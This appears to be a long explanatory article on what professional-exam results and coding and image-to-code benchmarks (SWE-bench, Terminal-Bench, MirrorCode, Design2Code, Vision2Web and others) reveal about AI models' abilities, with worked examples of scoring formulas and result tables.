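Suppose 90% of law graduates who pass the exam can interview a client competently, but only 60% of those who fail can. Passing is then useful evidence that a graduate can interview clients, even though the exam doesn't include an interview. But these percentages are for law graduates, and may not hold for an AI model that learned the law in a different way.

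A person's pass is also evidence of effort. In Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* (2025), the accounting professor Jack Castonguay argues that professional credentials show perseverance, time management and a willingness to learn. A model that answers the same exam in minutes shows none of these qualities. Examiners also assume them when setting the pass mark, since they choose it as the minimum a graduate with an ordinary education needs to know before starting work.

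### Do licensing scores predict how well people work?

All this assumes that people with higher scores do better work. The evidence is mixed, and weaker for law than for medicine.

A study in Nevada compared the bar exam scores of about 500 recently licensed lawyers with ratings of their work by supervisors, colleagues and judges. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reported a "negligible, although positive" relationship between multiple-choice scores and the ratings. Written scores were no more closely related to the ratings overall, though they correlated modestly with the judges' ratings. According to UC Law San Francisco's *Research by UC Law SF's David Faigman and Colleagues Spurs Bar Exam*, the state's supreme court used the findings when it overhauled lawyer licensing.

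The Nevada study included only people who eventually passed, so it cannot show how much harm the exam prevents by keeping others out of practice. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, examined that question more directly by studying four states that began in the 1980s to require the exam of graduates who had previously been exempt. Lawyers admitted without the exam received public sanctions at similar rates to the others for their first ten years. Small differences appeared after a decade, and larger but still modest ones after two. Sanctions are a crude measure, because a lawyer can do the job badly without ever receiving one.

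Medical researchers can compare doctors' exam scores with what happens to their patients. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked the licensing exam scores of 1,744 Pennsylvania doctors to the records of 150,907 hospital patients with conditions such as pneumonia and stroke. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%), after adjustment for age, illness and other differences. About 2.7% of the patients died, so this difference amounts to between one and two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

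Researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, carried out that study. They used the same hospital data as an earlier paper with a similar result, so neither independently confirms the other. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Do USMLE scores really predict patient care outcomes?* (2024), a commentary on medical education, criticised the earlier paper at length and noted that it also came from the board.

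Two other studies support this. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors. Those with higher certification scores had fewer patients who died or had to return to hospital, according to *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), an announcement from ABIM, the board that sets the exam. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked low marks in postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action.

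Gray and colleagues also compared patient outcomes with the ratings that doctors had received during their training, and found no link. If supervisors' ratings predict little about how patients fare, ratings of lawyers may also be a poor measure of lawyers' performance. The weak correlation in Nevada could then be due to the ratings as much as to the exam.

### Whether the reasoning carries over to models

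Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a human test loses its usual meaning outside the population on which its designers calibrated it. They compare giving such a test to an AI model to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

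Their argument depends on a property called measurement invariance. A test is invariant between two groups if people or models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In a simple statistical model, the score on question i is Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, where ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on that ability, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. For example, a question might ask about the four conditions that American federal courts set for expert testimony. Students who know all four have probably also studied how courts apply them. A model might recall the list from its training data but be much worse at applying it, so the same correct answer would be weaker evidence of skill.

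Sühr and colleagues show that invariance fails for a personality questionnaire, not a licensing exam. Katz and colleagues report multiple-choice accuracy by subject, which allows a rough check for the bar exam. If the exam worked the same way for GPT-4 as for people, one might expect both to do badly in the same subjects. Civil procedure was the worst subject for both. But torts, the law of civil wrongs, was among the best for people (71%) and the second worst for GPT-4 (64.9%), which did best on contracts (88.1%, against 70% for people). Across all seven subjects, the correlation between GPT-4's accuracy and people's is only about 0.25, and it turns negative without civil procedure. Seven subjects are too few to prove much, but they give no reason to assume invariance.

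The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, soon after GPT-4's release. They called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots" and argued that a model trained on many similar questions can often answer with shallower reasoning than a person needs. They also argued that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills.

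A law exam measures some real professional knowledge in a model, even if it measures nothing else. Lawyers need to know who inherits a house, for example, and a correct answer to that question is correct whether a person or a model gives it.

GPT-4's performance test results are also harder to dismiss as recall, because the tests are set in invented states and candidates must rely on the sources provided instead of the law they already know. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle, but it mostly kept to the materials. In one task, it worked out that a court in the fictional state of Franklin could annul a marriage but had no power over the couple's property elsewhere. The team marked these answers themselves, so the exact score is uncertain, but a model that could only repeat memorised law would not have produced that analysis.

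Another reply is that GPT-4 did well on many exams, and many good results are harder to explain away than one. OpenAI did not train it specifically for these exams. The results are good evidence that the model's knowledge covers many subjects. However, the pattern of scores would be surprising in a person. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the American graduate admission test, but between the 14th and 44th on a secondary-school exam in English language and composition.

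The choice of comparison group matters less for the newest models, because a model that misses a single question on a medical exam outranks nearly everyone in any group. But a higher score does not show that the exam measures the same thing in models as in people. The Pennsylvania results also can't be extended to a model by multiplying 6% by the number of standard deviations it scores above the average doctor, because that figure describes differences between people who had all been to medical school and could all examine a patient.

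Exam results predict the quality of people's work imperfectly, and in law they seem to predict it poorly, so it would be unfair to reject models' results for the same flaw. A fair test would hold models to the same standard as people and compare models' exam scores with the quality of their legal or clinical work. If the two were closely related, the exam would be a useful shortcut for judging models, even if it measured something different in them than in people.

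## Programming tests graded by running the code

A grader can check code by running it, whereas essay answers in law and finance need a marker, and markers can disagree about whether a candidate has passed. If a model writes a function to sort a list, a short script can run the function on a few hundred lists and compare each result with the correct order. The script applies the same standard to every model and costs almost nothing to run, and polished prose doesn't affect the result.

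A good result also needs less interpretation than an exam mark, because a function that sorts correctly is already a usable piece of work.

Running a program checks only the cases in the tests. For example, a leap-year function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four is right for 2023 and 2024 but wrong for 1900, so it would pass any set of tests without a century year. Such tests also don't show whether another programmer could read and maintain the code.

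### Single functions

In 2021, OpenAI released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, alongside Codex, a model it had trained on public code. Each problem gives the model being tested a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and the model writes the rest. A script then runs the function against about eight unit tests, which are small checks that a particular input gives the right output.

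Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working function on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test. Making k attempts and looking for a pass would give a very noisy estimate. OpenAI's method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the c attempts that pass, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain at least one pass:

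pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives only 0.83 because it allows the same failed attempt to be drawn more than once. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems.

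Pass@5 matters more when a programmer has a good set of tests and can run five versions to find one that works. Without tests, the programmer has to guess which of the five to trust, so pass@1 matters more. A model can also have a high pass@5 and still be unreliable. In the earlier example, both models succeed on half their attempts, but the erratic one has a pass@5 of about 0.97 and the steady one only 0.5.

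Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and about 70% with a hundred. GPT-4 reached 67% with one attempt in 2023. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI programming, reports best results above 95%, which means the top models fail at most about eight problems. HumanEval now mainly confirms that a model can turn a precise description into a few lines of Python. Programmers do this often, but usually inside a much larger program whose other parts they also have to understand.

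### Contest problems

Programming contests have harder problems. On Codeforces, a popular contest site, each problem describes the input, the required output, a memory limit and a time limit, often a second or two per test. The site runs every submission on hidden tests, and the program has to give the right output within both limits.

A program that gives the right answer can still fail if it is too slow. Suppose a problem asks for the two closest values in a list of 200,000 numbers, with a time limit of two seconds. Comparing every pair takes about 20 billion comparisons, far too many to finish in time. Sorting the list first and then comparing neighbours gives the same answer in a few million steps, so that program would pass.

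This limit applies equally to programs written by models and by people. The contest's overall time limit is harder to compare, because a person works alone for two or three hours, while a developer can run many copies of a model at once and fit thousands of hours of computation into the same period.

Codeforces ranks people with a version of the Elo system from chess. A contestant rated Rₐ should finish ahead of one rated R_b with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. To rate a model, researchers usually give it the problems from past contests, work out where its results would have placed it in the final standings, and calculate the rating that fits those places. Like a bar exam percentile, the rating depends on who else took part. It also depends on how many submissions the researchers allow.

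DeepMind's AlphaCode reached roughly the median contestant's level in simulated Codeforces contests in 2022. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* explains that it did so by generating large numbers of programs and filtering them. GPT-4, which did not use this method, was rated 392 the next year. Ratings then rose quickly with reasoning models. OpenAI reported 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for o3, which is higher than 99.8% of human contestants.

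OpenAI's results at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school pupils, show how much the number of submissions matters. The company entered a version of o1 that it had trained further for programming contests. With the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 of 600 points, around the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

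A year later OpenAI kept to the limit of 50 and outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants. It used a group of general-purpose reasoning models, none trained specially for the olympiad, so this is better evidence of breadth than the 2024 result. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, the best student team solved eleven, and Google's Gemini solved ten. OpenAI needed an unreleased experimental model for the last problem, so its customers could not have repeated the full result at the time.

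Old contest problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so a model may have seen them in training. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from contest sites and records the date of each, which lets researchers score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. They can also look for a sudden drop in scores at that date, which would suggest that the model had memorised earlier answers. A drop could also mean that the newer problems are harder, so it helps to check whether models with later training data do worse on the same problems. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists LiveCodeBench among its legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses longer tasks in its main index.

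Contest problems test whether a model can invent an algorithm and code it, and the best models now do this better than almost anyone. But these problems are tidier than most paid programming, which starts with software that somebody else wrote. Each contest problem fits on a page, has a known solution and needs a program that nobody will ever have to change.

### Repairing existing software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share projects and discuss faults in them. A project's collection of files is called its repository, and a report of a fault or a request for a change is called an issue.

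OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark works. Each task uses an issue that programmers have already resolved in one of twelve Python projects, with the repository restored to its state just before the fix. The model gets the text of the issue and the old repository, but not the tests, and must change the code so that it passes every test in two sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else.

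One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The reported issue is that the login code looks in the database even when nobody has entered a username. The programmers fixed this with two lines that stop the function early if the username or password is missing. Writing those lines is easier than solving many HumanEval problems. The main difficulty for a model is finding where to put them in a large project without breaking anything else.

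Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and in 2024 released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Claude 2 had solved about 2% of the original benchmark in 2023, and GPT-4o solved 33% of the Verified set at its release. The best score on the Verified set reached 80.9% by February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Anthropic then reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. These problems make the latest gains poor evidence of greater skill.

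SWE-bench Pro uses the same method on longer and more realistic changes, from public and private repositories. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Fable 5 scored the 80.3%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much wider spread than a saturated test would show. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

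Both benchmarks test one part of a programmer's job, making a change that someone else has already described. All the projects in the original SWE-bench are written in Python, and all are public, so they are easy to include in training data.

### Work in a terminal

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks in a terminal, a window in which a user types commands to a computer. An agent is a model plus software that lets it take actions and see the results. The agent works on an isolated computer, and when it finishes, a script checks what it has produced. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks inspired by problems from real workflows.

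The team released version 1.0 of the benchmark in May 2025 and had reached version 4.0 by August 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had broken because outside software changed after the benchmark's release, some gave a valid solution too little time or memory, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but barely changed the agents' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96). Rebuilding the ImageNet test also changed scores much more than rankings.

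GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on version 2.1 in September 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. A harder version, 3.0, had already come out in July. It has 74 tasks in seven domains, and agents may have to produce a repaired database, a mathematical proof, a musical score or a design for a machine part. The best score at its release was 34.4%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench.

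Neither figure is the share of all terminal work that Fable 5 can do. The builders look for tasks that are difficult for current models, and they have started to remove easy ones. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 drops eight tasks, two of them because every model in the latest generation solved them five times out of five. Removing two such tasks would lower a score of 25 out of 74 (34%) to 23 out of 72 (32%), even if the model hadn't changed. This policy makes the benchmark better at separating the leading models but worse at measuring breadth, because the score no longer includes some tasks that models have learned to do.

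### Rebuilding whole programs

MirrorCode tests agents on much larger jobs. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The research institute Epoch AI built the benchmark with METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced the first results in April, and the full benchmark followed in June.

The agent gets the program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original with any input and see the output. It has no internet access and no code to translate, so it has to plan the new program itself. Once it finishes, the graders copy its code to a separate computer that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't call the old one. They then run hundreds or thousands of tests and compare the output character by character. The agent has never seen about a third of these tests, so a program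 that only stores the expected answers would fail. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. The best-known result concerns gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The benchmark's builders guessed this range rather than measuring it. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure date command. They don't count as solved under the strict rule, so the benchmark's headline score leaves out some software that almost entirely works.

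The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 56%, but that every model failed the most complex programs. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility, according to figures in the newsletter Import AI (2026).

These results also depend on a large budget. Many coding benchmarks stop an agent after $1 to $10 of computing, even if the job would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It also leaves out the smallest programs, so its scores can't be compared with those in the original paper.

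Most of the target programs are open source, and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI tested whether models had memorised particular programs. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no signs of having memorised, and failed on some they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation may still have helped, but it doesn't explain the results by itself.

MirrorCode comes closest to the scale of a real software project, but it leaves out one of the hardest parts, which is deciding what the software should do. The model copies an existing program, so those decisions have already been made. A company ordering new software often can't describe what it wants until it has seen a first version, and skill at copying a finished program isn't enough to work that out.

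### The software around the model

A score on any of these longer tests depends on both the model and its wrapper, the software that shows files to the model, runs its commands, returns error messages and decides when to stop. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it reported that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench had ranged from 2.7% with an early wrapper to 28.3% with a later one.

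Scores now differ less between good wrappers. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a wrapper from the benchmark's builders. Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference for Fable 5 could easily be chance. The larger difference for GPT-5.5 is less likely to be. Anthropic itself reports 88.0% for Fable 5 on the same test.

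Time limits also matter. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes how the agent OB-1 had to resubmit its results with the correct limits. It still came first. Version 4.0 of the benchmark gives every task eight hours, which the leading models rarely or never use up.

Developers also let users choose how much effort a model puts into a task, which mostly means how long it reasons. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports results from November 2026 for FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project. At high effort, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task. At maximum effort, it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the next setting down. The cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 needed maximum effort, at $12.82 per task, to match Fable 5.2's result at high effort.

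The table gives leading results from the second half of 2026, with June included for the tests that have nothing newer.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Date | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | June | Anthropic's figure |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | June | Public tasks |
| MirrorCode | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | June | Simple wrapper with a shell and text editor |
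| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | July | Codex |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | September | Codex CLI |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | November | Second-highest effort setting |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | November | Anthropic's launch comparison |

GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on FrontierCode 2.0, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. Carbon ran at medium effort, so the setting may explain part of its gap to Fable 5.2. The three models finished in the same order on FrontierSWE v2, where Astra scored 65.5% and Carbon 61.2%.

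### Whether skill in code extends further

All the models in the table are general-purpose. In 2025, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* still reported that models specialised for code did better on coding benchmarks than general ones. If a general-purpose model leads in programming and also passes medical and finance exams, those separate scores are evidence that it covers several fields. Whether a high coding score alone predicts anything about other work is a separate question.

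Terminal-Bench-Science offers a partial check. It uses the same format as Terminal-Bench, but its 70 tasks come from scientists' own research in fields such as the life, physical and Earth sciences. Five models have taken both tests with the same wrappers.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 33.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.1% | 10.5% |
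| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The models rank in the same order on Terminal-Bench and the science tasks, and each scores 11 to 12 points lower on science. Sol and Fable 5 are nearly tied, as are Opus 4.8 and Terra, so the exact match is partly luck. But the stronger models clearly outscore the weaker ones on both tests, so someone who knew only the Terminal-Bench scores could have made a good guess about which models would do better on science.

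Claude Opus 5 has the best result on the science test but still fails most of the tasks, with a score of 30.0%. The two tests have a lot in common. The same team built both, an agent works through a terminal in each, and a scientist's data analysis is often programming done to answer a scientific question. The comparison is good evidence that skill in code extends to other work a model can do by writing code, which includes a large part of office and laboratory work. It isn't evidence about other kinds of work, such as interviewing a client.

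Training experiments suggest a more general link between code and reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere reported in 2024 that including code in a model's training data improved its reasoning about ordinary text by up to 8.2% in relative terms, compared with training on text alone. Their models were tiny by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the gain in programming was many times larger. An 8% gain in reasoning would not be enough to make a model that programs well good at legal work too.

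Models are also likely to improve faster at programming than at other skills, because developers can use the tests that grade a program to train a model, rewarding it whenever its code passes. The survey calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A developer can generate millions of such exercises and grade them overnight. That isn't possible for legal advice or nursing, where judging an answer takes an expert or a long wait for the outcome. Progress in fields without an automatic check may therefore be slower than rapid progress on code suggests.

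## Turning images into working code

In an image-to-code task, a model is given a picture, often a screenshot of a web page, and has to write code that reproduces it. The model has to read the text, judge sizes and colours, work out how the parts of the page fit together and write code that a browser can display. A mistake at any of these stages shows up in the result.

Researchers often treat image-to-code tasks as evidence of breadth because they test whether a model can use what it sees when it writes code. A model could do well on separate vision and coding tests and still fail at this. However, most of the images consist of text and rectangles, so a good score is little evidence that a model can read an X-ray or a floor plan.

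### From pix2code to a hand-drawn sketch

Tony Beltramelli's pix2code showed in 2017 that a neural network could translate a picture of an interface into code. According to *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the system wrote in a small language made for the purpose, and its dataset held 1,742 artificial interfaces. The small language made the problem manageable because the network chose among only a few kinds of element, but it could not represent most real pages. Pix2code could do only this one task, so its success was not evidence of breadth.

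Greg Brockman's launch demonstration of GPT-4 is relevant to breadth because GPT-4 was a general-purpose model. He sketched a website for jokes, and the model wrote the jokes and a working page with buttons that revealed the punchlines.

The demonstration would have been hard to score, because a rough sketch leaves the fonts, spacing and most of the wording open, so many different pages would count as correct. Researchers who wanted a score needed pictures with a known right answer.

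### How Design2Code scores a page

*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses real web pages, so the original page serves as the correct answer. It started from about 128,000 pages in a public web collection, filtered out unsuitable ones automatically and picked 484 by hand. About two-thirds of those are company sites, blogs or personal home pages. It replaced photos and videos with placeholders so that models don't have to reproduce images they were never given.

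The model receives a screenshot of a web page and writes one file of HTML, which holds the page's content and structure, and CSS, which sets its appearance. A browser displays the file, and a program compares a screenshot of the result with the original. Comparing the code directly would be unfair, because two programmers can build identical pages with very different code.

The program finds the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs those with the most similar wording. It then calculates five scores between 0 and 1, which researchers often multiply by 100.

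| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Block-match | The area of all paired blocks in both screenshots, divided by the area of all blocks in both |
| Text | Twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by the total number of characters in the two, averaged over pairs |
| Position | 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the centres of two paired blocks, whichever is larger, as a fraction of the page's width or height, averaged over pairs |
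| Colour | How close the text colours of two paired blocks are, by a standard formula based on human colour vision, averaged over pairs |
| CLIP | How similar the whole screenshots are once the text is masked, according to CLIP, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers |

Suppose a shop's page has a heading covering 18 units of area, a product description covering 80 and a "Buy" button covering 2. A model reproduces the heading and the description at the right size but leaves out the button. The paired blocks cover 98 units in each screenshot, or 196 together, and the missing button brings the total to 198. Block-match is 196/198, or 0.99.

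The model also writes "Summer sales" where the original heading was "Summer sale". The headings share 11 characters, counting spaces. Doubling that and dividing by the 23 characters in both headings gives 22/23, or 0.96. If the description's text is perfect, the text score averages 0.98. If the description is a tenth of the page's width too far to the right, its position score is 0.90 and the average position score is 0.95. The colours match, so the colour score is 1.

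This page scores at least 0.95 on all four measures, although users can't buy anything from it because a button is missing. The omission barely lowers the block-match score because the button is small. It doesn't affect the text, position and colour scores because they cover only paired blocks.

### What the scores showed in 2024, and what they show now

GPT-4o performed best in the original study. Si and colleagues also built a harder set of 80 pages, many of them very long or not in English.

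| Model and test set | Block-match | Text | Position | Colour | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, main set | 93.0 | 98.2 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4V, main set | 85.8 | 97.4 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o, hard set | 56.6 | 89.8 | 78.6 | 81.9 | 87.1 |
| Idefics2-8B revising its own page, main set | 12.3 | 22.6 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 78.4 |

On the hard set, GPT-4o's block-match fell by 36 points but its CLIP score fell by only 3. The small open model Idefics2-8B left out or garbled most of the content and still scored 78 on CLIP. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the benchmark in *MulFCoder*, and CLIP scores for plain HTML ranged only from 0.81 for a small, old model to 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A CLIP score of 80 is close to the bottom of the range that models get, even though it sounds high.

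Si and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 pages that GPT-4V had written and then revised, with five raters for each page. Most of a page's raters considered it similar enough in appearance and content to replace the original in 49% of cases, and preferred its design to the original's in 64%. The second figure reflects the raters' taste, since they may prefer a page because it departs from the original. Both figures describe a model from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

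The raters were also an imperfect check on the automatic scores. When they chose between two versions of a page, layout and missing content strongly influenced them, but more accurate text slightly lowered a version's chances of being chosen. People comparing two pages at a glance would probably overlook a wrong price.

Design2Code is now close to saturated. *Bowerbird* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a single visual score of 95.1 for its own model and 93.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its training method raised that model's score by only 1.6 points on Design2Code, but by more than 20 points on a harder website benchmark. *Vision-as-a-Tool* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test pages as mostly standard templates that even small specialised models can now reproduce accurately.

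### The code behind the picture

Programmers usually receive more than a screenshot of a design. Designers often work in Figma, a program whose files record the size, position and colour of every element. In *Figma2Code*, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the picture and the file data for 213 designs. They scored the appearance of the resulting pages and examined whether the code was responsive (the layout adapts to different screens) and maintainable (another programmer can easily understand and change it).

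To estimate responsiveness, the researchers counted how often the code used relative measurements, such as "half the screen" instead of "600 pixels", and how often it placed elements at fixed coordinates. To estimate maintainability, they counted labels that describe an element's purpose, such as "header", and one-off style values that a programmer would have to change individually.

GPT-5's pages looked most like the originals, with an image similarity of 0.84. But only 1.7% of its layout measurements were relative, and 38% of its style labels contained one-off values. Llama 4 Scout's pages looked much less like the originals (0.62), but only 0.9% of its style labels contained one-off values. Every model used relative measurements less than 5% of the time. Gui and colleagues think this is partly because models copy exact coordinates from the Figma file. Copying them helps a page match the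 picture at one screen size but makes it more likely to break at others.

The same trade-off appears in mobile apps. *Looks Right, Works Right* (2026) compares six models on 29 apps. Claude Opus 4.6 led on appearance but wrote more than twice as much code as GPT-5. The paper recommends GPT-5 to teams that care most about maintenance.

DesignBench covers more of a web programmer's routine. Its 900 tasks consist of 430 pages to build, 359 to edit and 111 to repair, either in plain HTML and CSS or in one of three frameworks, React, Vue and Angular. A framework is a toolkit of ready-made code with its own rules. A browser will display almost any HTML, however faulty, but framework code that breaks the rules may not run at all. When GPT-4o built pages in React, 97% of them compiled, compared with only 71% in Angular. Wu and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better in React,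 with 91% compiling, compared with 78% in Angular.

Frameworks also let a programmer write one template for an element such as a news item and reuse it for every item on the page. The nine models in DesignBench, all from early 2025 or before, reused templates this way in an average of 0.24% of React pages and 5% of Vue pages. They usually repeated the code for each item, so a programmer who later changed the design would have to edit every copy.

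The editing tasks also cast doubt on how much some of these tests depend on vision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 7.7 out of 10 when it was given only a picture of the page to be edited, 8.4 when it was given only the code, and 8.4 when it was given both. As with the scans in the Spanish medical exam, adding the picture made almost no difference, so a good editing score is poor evidence that a model can interpret images.

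### Websites that have to work

Vision2Web tests both how a website looks and whether it works. It has three kinds of task: static pages, interactive sites, and full-stack sites, which also need software behind the scenes to store and process data. One model compares the site's appearance with the design. Another operates the site in a browser, following set steps and checking that each has the expected result. Sun and colleagues tested 19 models, and the table includes six of them.

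| Model | Static pages | Interactive, appearance | Interactive, function | Full-stack, appearance | Full-stack, function | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | 82.6 | 92.8 | 75.1 | 81.0 | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 69.0 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.4 | 71.1 | 92.1 | 65.2 | 82.8 | 79.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.7 | 68.5 | 89.1 | 58.7 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.7 | 67.9 | 91.1 | 60.6 | 85.7 | 76.1 |
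| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.7 | 64.8 | 83.2 | 49.1 | 72.1 | 73.5 |

All six models score lower on appearance than on function. The OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's Codex and the others in Claude Code, so small differences between the companies' models may come from these tools.

The static tasks also check each page at desktop, tablet and phone size, which tests responsiveness more directly than counting units in the code. GPT-6 Astra scores 94.4 on desktop and 93.4 on phones, so the weakness that Gui and colleagues found in older models seems to have largely disappeared in the best new one, but Opus 4.8 drops from 82.0 to 70.9.

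Skill at copying a web page is a poor guide to skill at building a site. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (GLM-5V-Turbo Team, April 2026) reports scores for three models on both tasks. On Design2Code, which tests copying, the team's own model, GLM-5V-Turbo, led with 94.8, ahead of Kimi K2.5 with 91.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 77.3. The order reversed on Vision2Web, which tests site building, where Opus 4.6 scored 43.5, Kimi K2.5 33.2 and GLM-5V-Turbo 31.0.

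Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the team had trained GLM-5V-Turbo on turning interface pictures into code, which may explain why it did so much better on the simpler test. (Opus 4.6 scored 57.6 on Vision2Web when Sun and colleagues ran it, so scores from the two studies shouldn't be mixed.)

### Charts, drawings and solid objects

Other image-to-code tasks use different kinds of pictures instead of web pages. In chart-to-code tests, the model is given an image of a chart and writes a program, usually in Python, to redraw it. The model has to estimate the data from the image. Overall similarity is an especially poor measure of success here, because drawing a bar at 52 instead of 47 changes very few pixels but makes the chart wrong.

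Yang and colleagues used three sets of 100 pictures each. The first set contains complicated layouts such as magazine pages and posters, the second contains illustrations to redraw as geometric shapes, and the third shows objects from four sides, which the model has to rebuild in 3D. One measure is how well the copy's outlines line up with the original's. For the page layouts, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.71, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.65, GPT-5.5 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.33.

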